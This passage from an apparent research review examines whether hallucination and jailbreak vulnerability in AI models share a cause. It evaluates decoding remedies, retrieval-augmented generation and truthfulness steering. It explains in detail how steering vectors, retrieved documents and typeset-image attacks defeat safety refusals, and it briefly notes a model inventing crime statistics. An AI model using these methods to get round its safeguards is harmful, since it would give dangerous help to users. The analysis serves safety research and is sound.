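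| AdaShield-Static | 30.2% | 27.8% | 28.6% | 23.6% |

The other benchmark and the other attack gave similar results. The hallucination remedies reduced attack success more than Goal Prioritization did for both models and both attacks.

The direction of these changes fits a common cause, but their sizes fit less well. If all four remedies worked by weakening one shared factor, the remedy that helped most with one failure should also help most with the other. But AdaShield-Static was the best of the four against jailbreaks and the worst against hallucination, in every combination of model and test. OPERA was always the best against hallucination but only third against jailbreaks. So at least part of each remedy's effect must be specific to one failure.

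### Scores below chance

Jin and colleagues' models started with surprisingly low hallucination scores, 19.6% and 15.2%, and even their best result, 42.8%, is worse than random guessing. On the full set of 1,129 HallusionBench questions, Guan and colleagues report 45.96% accuracy for guessing, about 47% for the larger LLaVA-1.5 and 35.78% for MiniGPT-4.

Jin and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 500 questions. If they favoured questions that the models got wrong, almost any disturbance would raise the score. For example, if LLaVA-1.5 answers 19.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, reversing a random 21% of its answers gives:

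0.196 × 0.79 + 0.804 × 0.21 ≈ 0.324

That matches the improvement from Goal Prioritization. Alternatively, the models may often have given replies that the scorer could not parse as yes or no. An instruction to give a clear final response could then raise the score without making the model better at recognizing what is in the image.

Another interpretation is more favourable to the common-cause claim. Guan and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer yes whatever the question. This looks like a mild form of over-compliance, and a remedy that reduced it might also make the model less willing to follow harmful instructions. HallusionBench measures this bias by comparing how often a model says yes with how often yes is correct, but Jin and colleagues did not report that measure.

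### How VCD changes the answers

Later work makes this interpretation unlikely for VCD. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 questions about whether an object was in an image. When the model wrongly said yes, VCD should have pushed it towards no, but in 96.5% of these cases VCD pushed it further towards yes, by nearly as much as when yes was correct. If a habit of saying yes were the shared factor, VCD should have made LLaVA-1.5 easier to jailbreak.

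Bendre and colleagues also asked for descriptions of images. When LLaVA-1.5 chose each token at random according to its probability, 57.4% of its descriptions mentioned an object that was not there. VCD lowered this only to 57.2%, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, lowered it to 50.0%. When the researchers replaced VCD's contrast with random noise of a similar size, the rate was 51.4%. They concluded that any improvement comes from VCD's restriction to probable tokens, which makes its output more like that of greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already called VCD's reported gains on yes-or-no questions highly misleading.

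Jin and colleagues did not compare VCD with greedy decoding or random noise, and they do not state how the unmodified models chose their words. If those models sampled at random, a shift towards greedy decoding might explain some of the hallucination results. It explains the jailbreak results poorly, because favouring the model's most probable words should not stop most successes of an attack that already works 82.2% of the time. OPERA needs a similar comparison with ordinary beam search.

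### Failing to read the image

The typeset-text attack works only if the model can read the words in the image. A decoding method that interferes with that reading would lower the attack's success rate without making the model safer.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this possibility in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*. They tested six hallucination remedies, including VCD, on three models, including LLaVA-1.5. In 18 tests of fine-grained perception, only two scores improved by more than one percentage point, and most fell. They did not measure reading separately or test OPERA. Given its design, VCD might even help with reading. The noise in the copied image makes small print illegible, so the contrast should favour words that the model can see only in the clear image.

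Fazli and colleagues also found that remedies often reduce hallucination by making descriptions less informative. In LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object correlated with the share of real objects mentioned (r = 0.73). A vaguer reply to a harmful request might also not count as unsafe. But in this test VCD produced wordier descriptions with more hallucinations, so vagueness probably doesn't explain its results on jailbreaks.

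### Prompts that ask for care

Both defensive prompts ask the model to think or look carefully before answering, which may help with an optical illusion for reasons unrelated to safety. *RapGuard* (2024) reports that AdaShield raised a LLaVA model's score on a general visual test from 33.2 to 36.0, with improvements in all six skills, including mathematics and reading text. CogVLM's score fell from 50.0 to 49.4. Better mathematics under a safety prompt would not show that arithmetic mistakes and jailbreaks share a cause, and the same applies to better answers about illusions.

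Jin and colleagues did not report how often the defended models refused harmless requests. The models' hallucination scores provide a partial check, because a refusal would not normally count as a correct answer, so a model that refused everything would have scored close to zero. The models could still have become more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled the attacks, such as a recipe typeset in an image.

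In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) tested simplified defensive prompts and an image-based defence on eight newer models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families. They estimated that only 0.52% of 28,000 answers to harmless questions were refusals. Their keyword judge flagged 7,532 answers as refusals, 54.6 times the estimated number. Most of these repeated the defence's safety language and then answered the question.

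The same mistake could make a defence look effective against harmful requests. Goal Prioritization has the model write about safety first, so a keyword judge might misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal. Nutfullin and colleagues checked a sample of attacks and found that the keyword judge missed 13 of the 43 responses that a language-model judge labelled harmful. Jin and colleagues do not say which judge they used.

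Other measurements also suggest that Jin and colleagues' scoring was unusual. Jin and colleagues report that, without a defence, the typeset-text attack succeeded 82.2% of the time against LLaVA-1.5 and 74.8% against MiniGPT-4. Figures in *MMJ-Bench* (2024) imply rates of 50.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 6% for a 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. The requests and the version of MiniGPT-4 may differ, but the gap for MiniGPT-4 is very large.

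### The closest comparison

No published study appears to have repeated the full exchange in text-only or newer vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues come closest, having tested VCD and RLAIF-V, a training method that uses AI feedback to reduce hallucination, on the same size of LLaVA-1.5. Their jailbreak score is an average over three kinds of attack, and a higher score means a safer model. The original model scored 37.37, compared with 28.53 with VCD and 56.39 with RLAIF-V.

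They conclude that hallucination remedies do not reduce safety risks, but the RLAIF-V result seems to contradict this. The score reported for VCD, 28.53, is exactly the original model's average in another table in the paper, which gives its scores on the three attacks as 56.92, 22.41 and 6.25. Either one of the tables contains an error or their baselines come from different runs. VCD may have made the model less safe or had no effect, but neither table shows an improvement close to the one Jin and colleagues found.

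The RLAIF-V result is the better evidence for a link, because the improvement is large compared with either baseline. One possible explanation is that the model became less over-compliant. Its score for protecting private information also rose, from 26.78 to 64.82. These tasks largely test whether a model refuses, so RLAIF-V seems to have increased refusals more widely.

The effect on truthfulness was mixed. RLAIF-V raised the score for basic perception from 66.9 to 74.6, but the score for resisting misleading questions and images fell from 48.41 to 38.40. A less compliant model should have resisted them better. This comparison is uncertain too. All eight methods in the study scored between 35 and 41 on that measure, which suggests the baseline may again come from a different run.

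In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues tested four safety methods and found that all of them lowered truthfulness. On tasks without misleading material, the original model scored 54.06 and the four safer versions scored between 47.95 and 51.89. This shows that making a model safer need not make it more truthful. It does not directly contradict Jin and colleagues' results, because none of the four methods was a defensive prompt like theirs. In experiments on text-only models, steering towards truthfulness also tends to let more jailbreaks succeed, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found.

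It is hard to predict how swapping the remedies would affect newer models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that under the typeset-text attack, Qwen2-VL-72B refused 22.5% of the time and GPT-4o 99.5%. A hallucination remedy could barely improve the safety of a model that already refuses almost every such request.

### The missing experiment

A better experiment would compare each remedy with a control that lacks the part that is supposed to make it work. The control for VCD would be random noise of the same size, with the same restriction to probable tokens. The control for OPERA would be ordinary beam search. The control for the defensive prompts would be an equally long prompt that asks the model to look carefully and think first but does not mention safety.

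Researchers would present each harmful request both as text in an image and as typed text beside a neutral picture. They would also ask the model to transcribe the text in the image. If a remedy stopped the attacks only when the model could no longer read the image, it would not have made the model more cautious.

To test a remedy on jailbreaks, researchers would count needless refusals of harmless requests written in the same formats as the jailbreak prompts. They would also use a judge that saw only the final answer, without any preamble about safety. For hallucination, they would use a random sample of questions and measure the model's tendency to say yes.

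If over-compliance causes both failures, the real remedies should reduce both more than their imitations do. That advantage should remain when the harmful requests are typed, and the model should also say yes less often when the correct answer is no. A shared pathway could produce much the same results, so distinguishing it from a common cause would also require experiments on the model's internal components.

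## Retrieval: better grounded answers and their effect on safety

The remedies that Jin and colleagues swapped between hallucination and jailbreaks either change how a model selects words or prompt it to be careful. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged and adds retrieved documents to its input before it answers.

### How retrieval reduces false answers

A RAG system needs a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, which developers split into passages. When a user asks a question, a search program called a retriever scores the passages for relevance. BM25, a common method, looks for words that a passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The system then puts the best few passages into the prompt, with the question and an instruction to answer from them:

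response = model(instruction + documents + question)

Without retrieval, a model can reliably give an obscure person's birthday only if it learned the date in training. If a retrieved passage states the date, the model only has to find and repeat it. Retrieval therefore mainly reduces the first factor in hallucination, the chance that the model does not know the answer.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much web search reduces hallucination on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding. Outside coding, they asked models to cite their sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. Web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, both leading models at the time.

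Search did not always reduce hallucination. With search, Claude's hallucination rate on coding questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. On research questions, search nearly stopped GPT-5.2 from citing papers that do not exist, but the cited papers still did not support 51.6% of its claims. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

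### A test that does not teach the model to decline

Retrieval gives a model knowledge without training it to withhold answers. If over-compliance causes both hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability, and retrieval doesn't change over-compliance, then retrieval should reduce false answers and leave harmful compliance unchanged.

However, retrieval may also change how readily a model answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that fall is desirable, since the documents answered some of the questions. But when the documents lacked the necessary information, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may raise a model's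 confidence. These models are now old, but the result shows that retrieval can give a model information it lacked and also make it more willing to answer.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when every retrieved document is irrelevant, models tend to decline questions they could have answered correctly.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models, including Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 5,592 undisguised harmful questions from nine existing datasets. Each model answered the questions once without retrieved text and once with five paragraphs that BM25 had picked from about 20 million in English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe.

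With retrieval, the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the researchers checked the documents with two language models and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of documents contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe response 31.5% of the time with those sets, and still did so 7.9% of the time with safe documents.

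Of all the model's unsafe responses with retrieval, 81.8% came from safe documents. This share is so large mainly because safe documents were so common:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Document sets that contained a harmful answer were about four times as likely to produce an unsafe response, but they were too rare to explain most of the increase. If safe documents had left the rate of unsafe responses at 0.3%, the overall rate would have been only about 2%.

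The unsafe rate changed markedly in eight of the eleven models. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without retrieval to 11.4% with safe documents, and that of Mistral-7B (version 0.3) rose from 20.5% to 35.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B's rate fell from 3.4% to 2.2%, but the model was also bad at using documents. It declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text, while no other model declined more than 5%.

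The judge, Llama Guard 2, is a possible weakness because its labels matched a second judge's only 85% of the time. If it sometimes misclassified a summary of a sensitive article as harmful help, the measured effect of retrieval would be too large. The 16 risk categories range from malware to tailored financial advice, so a response labeled unsafe was not always dangerous.

An and colleagues also tried two attacks that search automatically for text to add to a harmful request. Most of the prompts that had worked on Llama-3-8B without documents failed when documents were added. This is weak evidence that retrieval protects a model, because the added text is tuned to one exact prompt and almost any change can make it fail. The attacks worked much better when the researchers tuned them with documents in place. Still, the results mean that retrieval can make a model more likely to answer a plain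 harmful question while lowering the measured success of a particular attack.

### Changing one factor at a time

In the Wikipedia experiment, the retriever chose the documents, so their content varied from question to question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, and tested five open models on 346 of them in four conditions:

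- no documents;
- an article with all or part of the answer;
- articles on the same topic without the answer;
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as arboretums.

A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three judge models flagged it. For all five models, unsafe responses were most common with the exact-answer article and least common with random articles. With on-topic articles, the unsafe rates of Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rose slightly from a very low level, and only Qwen's rose clearly.

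The researchers separately measured how often each model gave the correct answer, including on a set of harmless questions:

| Model | Harmless, no documents | Harmless, answer supplied | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, random articles | Harmful, on-topic articles | Harmful, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
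| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Accuracy on the harmful questions was generally higher than the unsafe rate. The judges missed some harmful answers, particularly descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. They also rated some answers as safe that gave the information but said it was for education only.

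Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted the refusals by reason and found that those for lack of information generally increased with on-topic articles and again with random ones, so the low unsafe rate with random articles does not mean that the models became better at recognising harm. Without documents, for example, Phi declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful, but with articles about gardening, it declined because the documents did not mention the subject. The second refusal is an abstention that would disappear if a better search found the right article.

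Retrieval also changes how models decline harmless questions. Without retrieval, models in *DeclineCraft* (2026) rejected the premise in 32.4% of their responses to unanswerable questions. After a single search, they did so in only 13.8%, and most model families mainly said that they did not know. A total count of refusals would not show this kind of change.

### Why documents make models less safe

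Harmful content in the documents clearly matters. Llama's accuracy on harmful questions rose from 6.4% to 41.3% when the documents contained the answer. But some of that rise may have come from the documents supplying knowledge Llama lacked, rather than from a greater willingness to help. Without documents, Llama could answer only 4.5% of the harmless questions, so it probably didn't know the answers to many of the harmful ones either.

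Prompt length is another possible explanation, because developers do much of their safety training on short conversations, which might not prepare a model for long prompts. If length alone were responsible, random articles should also make models less safe, and they did not. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not match the lengths. In the one example they give in full, the on-topic articles have about 34,000 characters, the random ones about 8,000 and the exact-answer article about 9,000. Still, the exact-answer condition was the most harmful even though it usually had only one article.

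Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that prompt length doesn't explain the drop in safety. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, they gave models access to Wikipedia or the web and found that a single document caused most of the drop. Retrieving up to ten documents in each of four rounds of searching added little to it. An and colleagues did find more unsafe responses as they added documents, but the extra documents also brought in more relevant material, which could also explain the increase. None of these experiments used book-length prompts, where length could still matter on its own.

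In one study, retrieved web pages made models' responses more harmful when the pages were relevant to the request, but not when they were off-topic. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models real web pages and scored the harmfulness of their responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an off-topic page and 2.66 with a page on the topic of the request. Even on-topic pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25.

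The harmful details in those responses were often absent from the page, so the models must have supplied them. When Nawal and colleagues masked the topic-specific words, the models refused again. An and colleagues also saw models use internal knowledge this way, and found that they repurposed harmless information. For example, a model given an article on climate change denial and how to counter it used it to write a speech promoting denial.

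It is less clear why on-topic articles had so little effect on most models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark contains requests for specific information but none to write harmful content, whereas the Wikipedia experiment included requests for guides and speeches. A model can write a misleading speech from loosely related material, but to copy a specific fact it needs a document that contains it.

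The instruction to answer from the documents may also weaken safety training. An and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse direct questions but not to refuse when their task is to summarise sources. This would be mismatched generalisation, one of Wei and colleagues' two causes of jailbreaks. The wording of the instruction seems to matter little, since models gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate when it also allowed them to use their own knowledge.

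An instruction to use the documents cannot be sufficient by itself, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the same instruction with random articles. A model that follows it should then say that the articles don't contain the answer. But other instructions do affect refusals. When Yu and colleagues told a Llama 3.2 model with Wikipedia access to consider safety before searching and answering, its refusal rate rose from 86% to 97% on one set of harmful requests and from 65% to 75% on another.

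Retrieved documents raise the risk most when they contain an answer to the harmful question, but relevant documents without an answer can also raise it in some models. This second effect may be small in models with stronger safety training. Nawal and colleagues found that on-topic pages opposing the harmful act raised the harm score by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

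### Is it a true dissociation?

Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured hallucination. The first study tested accuracy on harmless questions only with documents, so it has no baseline without them. The second has a baseline but counts correct answers, without separating false answers from abstentions.

Its figures still limit how the hallucination rate could have changed. With the answer supplied, Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 87.8% of harmless questions, so it gave false answers to at most 12.2%. Without documents, it was correct on 4.5%. Supplying the answer must therefore have lowered its hallucination rate, unless it had abstained on at least 83.3% of the questions without documents. Few small models abstain that often, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's 100% abstention rate shows that it is possible.

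Yu and colleagues come closer to testing both problems together. With access to Wikipedia, the Llama 3.2 model's answers to factual questions improved from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point quality scale, though this score does not measure false statements separately. The model also refused fewer harmful requests, with refusals falling from 98% to 86% on one benchmark and from 82% to 65% on the other. Some of the responses that were not refusals were harmless, but the safety score on the second benchmark also fell, from 4.71 to 4.29 out of 5.

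Together, these results make it very likely that retrieval can reduce hallucination and increase harmful compliance in the same model. This is a dissociation between the two failure rates, and it is strong evidence against expecting a more factual system to be automatically safer.

It does not refute over-compliance as a common cause, because retrieval does not weaken over-compliance and may strengthen it. Take the earlier invented model, with a hallucination rate of 0.32 and jailbreak compliance of 0.55. Suppose retrieval cuts the share of answers it lacks from 40% to 10% but also halves its tendency to withhold anything. It then guesses on 90% of the questions it can't answer, and withholds help in only 25% of the attacks it recognises:

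new hallucination rate = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

new jailbreak compliance = 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.775

Hallucination falls while jailbreak vulnerability rises, even though a single tendency contributes to both. The model is more ready to guess, but its added knowledge hides this.

On-topic documents without the answer offer a way to separate the two effects, because they supply little of the information the model lacks. If they make it more likely to answer in general, it should give more false answers to harmless questions and more help with harmful ones. Qwen's results hint at how this might look. With on-topic articles, its unsafe rate rose clearly, but its accuracy on the same questions only rose from 15.9% to 17.3%, about five more correct answers out of 346. In one case it said that the documents lacked the information, then gave harmful instructions. Some of its additional harmful responses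 may have been partly invented, but the benchmark did not check for this.

A proper test would ask the same models harmless and harmful questions of the same kind under four conditions: with no documents, random articles, on-topic articles and exact answers. The articles would need to be the same length in every condition. Graders would sort replies to the harmless questions into correct answers, false answers and abstentions. For the harmful questions, they would separate safety refusals from abstentions and check any answers for accuracy. If over-compliance links hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability, the models that guess more with on-topic articles should also give more harmful help. If only guessing or only harmful help increases, the two tendencies are probably separate.

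## Steering models towards truthfulness and measuring jailbreak success

Truthfulness steering shifts a model's activations towards values associated with true answers, whereas retrieval adds information to the prompt. If over-compliance caused both hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability, and steering towards truth weakened it, the model should become more truthful and harder to jailbreak. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found instead that their model gave more help with harmful requests as its truthfulness score rose.

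### How truthfulness steering works

Many of these methods act on attention heads. Each layer of a language model contains many heads that perform attention in parallel, each with its own attention weights and output. Llama-3-8B, the model used in most of Mahmoud and colleagues' steering experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all.

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a method from 2023, starts by running the model on questions with true and false answers and recording the output of every head. Researchers then train a separate probe on each head to predict whether the answer is true. Some heads allow much better predictions than others. ITI selects the best ones and shifts their outputs while the model writes:

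new head output = old head output + α × σ × truthful direction

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along the truthful direction. If α is 5, ITI moves the output five standard deviations in that direction.

TruthX (2024) uses an autoencoder, a network that converts activations into another form and then reconstructs them. Training the autoencoder separates information about truthfulness from information about the text's meaning. TruthX then changes only the truthfulness part and converts the result back into activations.

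The usual test for such methods is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One question is how long you should wait before reporting a missing person. You don't have to wait, but many people believe you do, and models learn the mistake from what people write. Repeating a misconception differs from guessing a stranger's birthday, because the model has learned a wrong answer rather than made one up. Over-compliance does not obviously explain these learned errors, so a model's TruthfulQA score could improve without the model guessing less.

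### Higher truthfulness scores and fewer refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues applied ITI and TruthX to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it harmful requests from two standard sets, AdvBench and StrongReject. They used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify whether the responses were safe. Both methods improved the TruthfulQA score and raised the attack success rate on each set of requests. The requests printed in the paper are plain ones, so the steering, rather than a clever prompt, seems to have broken the refusals.

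They then tried to capture hallucination in a single direction. They fine-tuned the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, but the fine-tuning could only add multiples of one fixed vector to the model's activations. That vector therefore had to capture whatever the model learned from the wrong answers. Adding it should make the model hallucinate more, and subtracting it should make the model more truthful.

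Without steering, the model scored 14.4 on TruthfulQA and gave unsafe responses to 0.8% of the AdvBench requests (the attack success rate). Mild steering towards truth changed little, and at strength 2 the TruthfulQA score was 15.6 and the attack success rate 2.2%. At strength 3, the score rose to 20.2 and the attack success rate to 27.9%. At the highest strength, 5, the score was 26.1 and the attack success rate 74.8%. On StrongReject, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% without steering to 40.9% at strength 3 and 66.5% at strength 5.

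A larger dose had a larger effect, which is good evidence that the steering caused the refusals to fail. It is much weaker evidence that truthfulness was the reason. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, give a simple account of how a vector for any purpose could do the same. Suppose a model refuses when its activation h scores above some threshold on a harmfulness direction w. Steering along a vector v changes the score:

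new harm score = w·h + α × (w·v)

If w·v is negative, each step of steering brings every harmful request closer to the threshold. If, for example, the requests start evenly spread between 2 and 5 points above it and each step removes one point, none will have fallen below the threshold after two steps, a third will have after three, and two thirds after four. The real AdvBench figures at those strengths were 2%, 28% and 69%. The match is only rough, since all the requests in the example would fall below the threshold after five steps, while the real rate levelled off at 75%. But a vector for politeness or French grammar would produce the same kind of curve if it pointed away from w.

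Before steering, the model already refused almost everything. Its attack success rate of 0.8% could hardly fall, so any disturbance that affected refusals at all would raise it. When Mahmoud and colleagues steered the model towards hallucination, its TruthfulQA score fell to 10.7 and the attack success rate on AdvBench fell to 0.2%, but the drop in attack success amounts to only about three responses. A jailbreak that already worked half the time would have left room for the rate to rise or fall.

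### What the truthfulness score measured

The baseline of 14.4 is puzzling because the same model scores 34.8 on TruthfulQA's MC1 measure elsewhere in the paper. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any wrong one. Mahmoud and colleagues do not explain which measure produced 14.4.

They also mention 800 samples from a held-out test set. If these were 800 different questions, only 17 of the 817 would have been left for training. More probably, some questions appear more than once in the samples, or the training and test questions overlap. An overlap would be serious because subtracting the vector would then make the model less likely to give the particular wrong answers it had trained on, without necessarily making it more truthful about anything else.

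Another problem is that the vector came only from wrong answers in TruthfulQA, which are short and blunt as well as false, so it may have captured their style too. In that case, subtracting it would make the model wordier and more like an eager assistant, and several of the harmful responses in the paper begin by saying that the model is happy to help. To check this, researchers could train another vector on the correct answers, written in the same style. If subtracting that vector also made the model stop refusing harmful requests, the falsehood of the original answers would not explain the effect.

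Part of the trade-off follows from how Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness. They require a truthful model to give correct answers "while minimizing unnecessary suppression of information". By that standard, a model that refuses fewer sensitive but legitimate questions is more truthful, even if its beliefs about the world are the same.

In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary model declines to answer a question about race and crime, while the response labelled truthful gives crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which is very unlikely in real statistics, so the model almost certainly made them up.

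If strong steering often has this effect, the model becomes more likely both to invent facts and to help with harmful requests. Over-compliance predicts this, even though the TruthfulQA score suggests that the two failures moved in opposite directions. Mahmoud and colleagues did not include a set of obscure factual questions with abstentions counted separately, which would show whether the steered model guesses more.

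Their attack success rates probably contain some errors as well. One example of a successful attack under ITI is a request for a tutorial on starting a fire that spreads "quickly and safely", which the model answered with instructions for lighting a campfire in a fire pit. Most of the other examples are plainly harmful, though, and a few such mistakes could not account for a rise from 0.8% to 74.8%.

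### The search for shared attention heads

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the trade-off arises because some attention heads support both false answers and refusals, so steering that weakens those heads would reduce both. That would be a shared pathway, unlike over-compliance, which should make false answers more common as refusals become rarer.

To find hallucination heads, they gave the model questions with two options, A and B, one right and one wrong. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less probable each answer became:

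head's score = (fall in log-probability of wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of right answer)

Suppose switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.2. The head's score is the difference, 0.3, which means the head favoured the wrong answer. The same method identified refusal heads, with a harmful request as the question and a refusal and a harmful reply as the two options.

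The hallucination heads were most active in the middle and later layers. Steering towards truth weakened them, and it weakened the refusal heads too. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the overlap between the two groups as notable, but they do not compare it with chance. Two random groups of 143 heads each would be expected to share 20:

143 × 143 / 1,024 ≈ 20

The test format could also have produced some of the overlap. In both searches, the model had to choose between the letters A and B, so heads that help with multiple-choice questions in general might appear in both groups. Running the same search on an unrelated task, such as simple arithmetic with two options, would show how many such heads there are.

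The choice of harmful requests is a bigger problem. Mahmoud and colleagues searched for refusal heads using 157 StrongReject requests, which they chose because truthfulness steering had already made the model comply with them. Steering must have weakened something that supports refusal on these requests, or the model would still have refused, so the finding that steering suppresses refusal heads was close to guaranteed. Requests that the steered model still refused might have given a different result.

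As a final test, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled 20 of the overlapping heads in the unsteered model, and the attack success rate rose on both sets of requests. This supports the claim that the heads matter for refusal, although the test also strengthened the heads that do not support refusal, which alone might have had some effect. The test does not show that the overlapping heads matter for hallucination. If they contribute to both behaviours, disabling them should also have reduced false answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues report only the attack success rate. They also did not disable 20 refusal heads from outside the overlap for comparison.

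### Results for larger models

In an appendix, Mahmoud and colleagues apply ITI to Llama-2 chat models of three sizes and conclude that the trade-off persists in larger models. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 26.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 8.9% for the 13-billion and 20.6% for the 70-billion. On StrongReject, the rates were 13.7%, 23.6% and 8.3%. Neither set shows a steady trend with size, and the 13-billion model was the safest on AdvBench but the least safe on StrongReject.

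These results also lack a baseline, because the paper doesn't report the models' attack success rates without ITI or their TruthfulQA scores. Xiong and colleagues provide a rough baseline for the smallest model, which, without steering, complied with none of the 400 plain requests in HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Most of its 26.0% attack success rate under ITI is therefore probably a real increase, even though the requests and judge were different.

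### Steering that has nothing to do with truth

None of these experiments included a random vector of the same length or a vector for an unrelated purpose. Other studies have tested such vectors on similar models, but with different requests and judges.

Korznikov and colleagues tested each of 1,000 random steering vectors on 100 harmful requests. On average, Llama-3-8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10% of the time. Their judge counted incoherent responses as safe, so nonsense did not inflate these figures. However, the vectors were very long. For Llama, each was twice as long as the average activation at the steered layer. On a single test request, compliance rose with vector length up to a point, then fell as the text became incoherent.

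These figures come from the first version of the paper, which gave an overall range of 2% to 27%. Korznikov and colleagues lowered the range to 1% to 13% in the ICLR 2026 version, so the average of 17% for Llama may be too high. In the first version, vectors for recognisable, harmless concepts did slightly more damage than random vectors, but the later abstract describes the harm as comparable.

Xiong and colleagues steered models to reply in JSON, a format for structured data, which is useful to developers and unrelated to truth or safety. For the steering vector, they took the average activation on requests with an instruction to use JSON and subtracted the average on the same requests without it. In Llama-2-7B, steering raised the share of replies in valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 0% to 11.5%. When they added an automated attack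 based on persuasion, the success rate was 77% without steering and 88.75% with it.

They also steered models to be more compliant, which raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate on plain requests from 2% to 38.5%. This control is less useful because their compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its effect on harmful requests is unsurprising.

Li and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%, while its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell only from 78.2 to 77.2. A model can evidently become much easier to jailbreak while losing little of its knowledge.

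| Steering towards | Model | Attack success without steering | With steering | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, single direction | Llama-3-8B | 0.8% | 74.8% | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Compliance | Llama-3-8B | 2% | 38.5% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Random directions, average | Llama-3-8B | about 0% | 17% | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Truthfulness, ITI | Llama-2-7B | not reported | 26.0% | Mahmoud and colleagues |
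| JSON format | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.5% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Self-awareness | Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 42% | Li and colleagues |

A data format such as JSON may affect refusals by changing how a response begins. A refusal usually starts with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", but a JSON reply starts with a bracket, and once a model has begun an answer it tends to continue. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changes a model's word choices most in the first few tokens of its response. Some of the harmful responses that Mahmoud and colleagues print begin with the garbled words "I'm't" and "I'm'd", as if a refusal and an offer of help had run together. Truthfulness steering may therefore also break refusals in the first few tokens.

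Xiong and colleagues also mapped the model's activations for harmful requests at a late layer. JSON steering moved 58.2% of these requests to the harmless side of a boundary, compared with 60.8% for compliance steering. The map reduces thousands of dimensions to two and distorts distances, so the exact percentages mean little. But their similarity suggests that a vector need not concern safety to make the model represent a harmful request as harmless.

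### How much of the effect is specific to truthfulness

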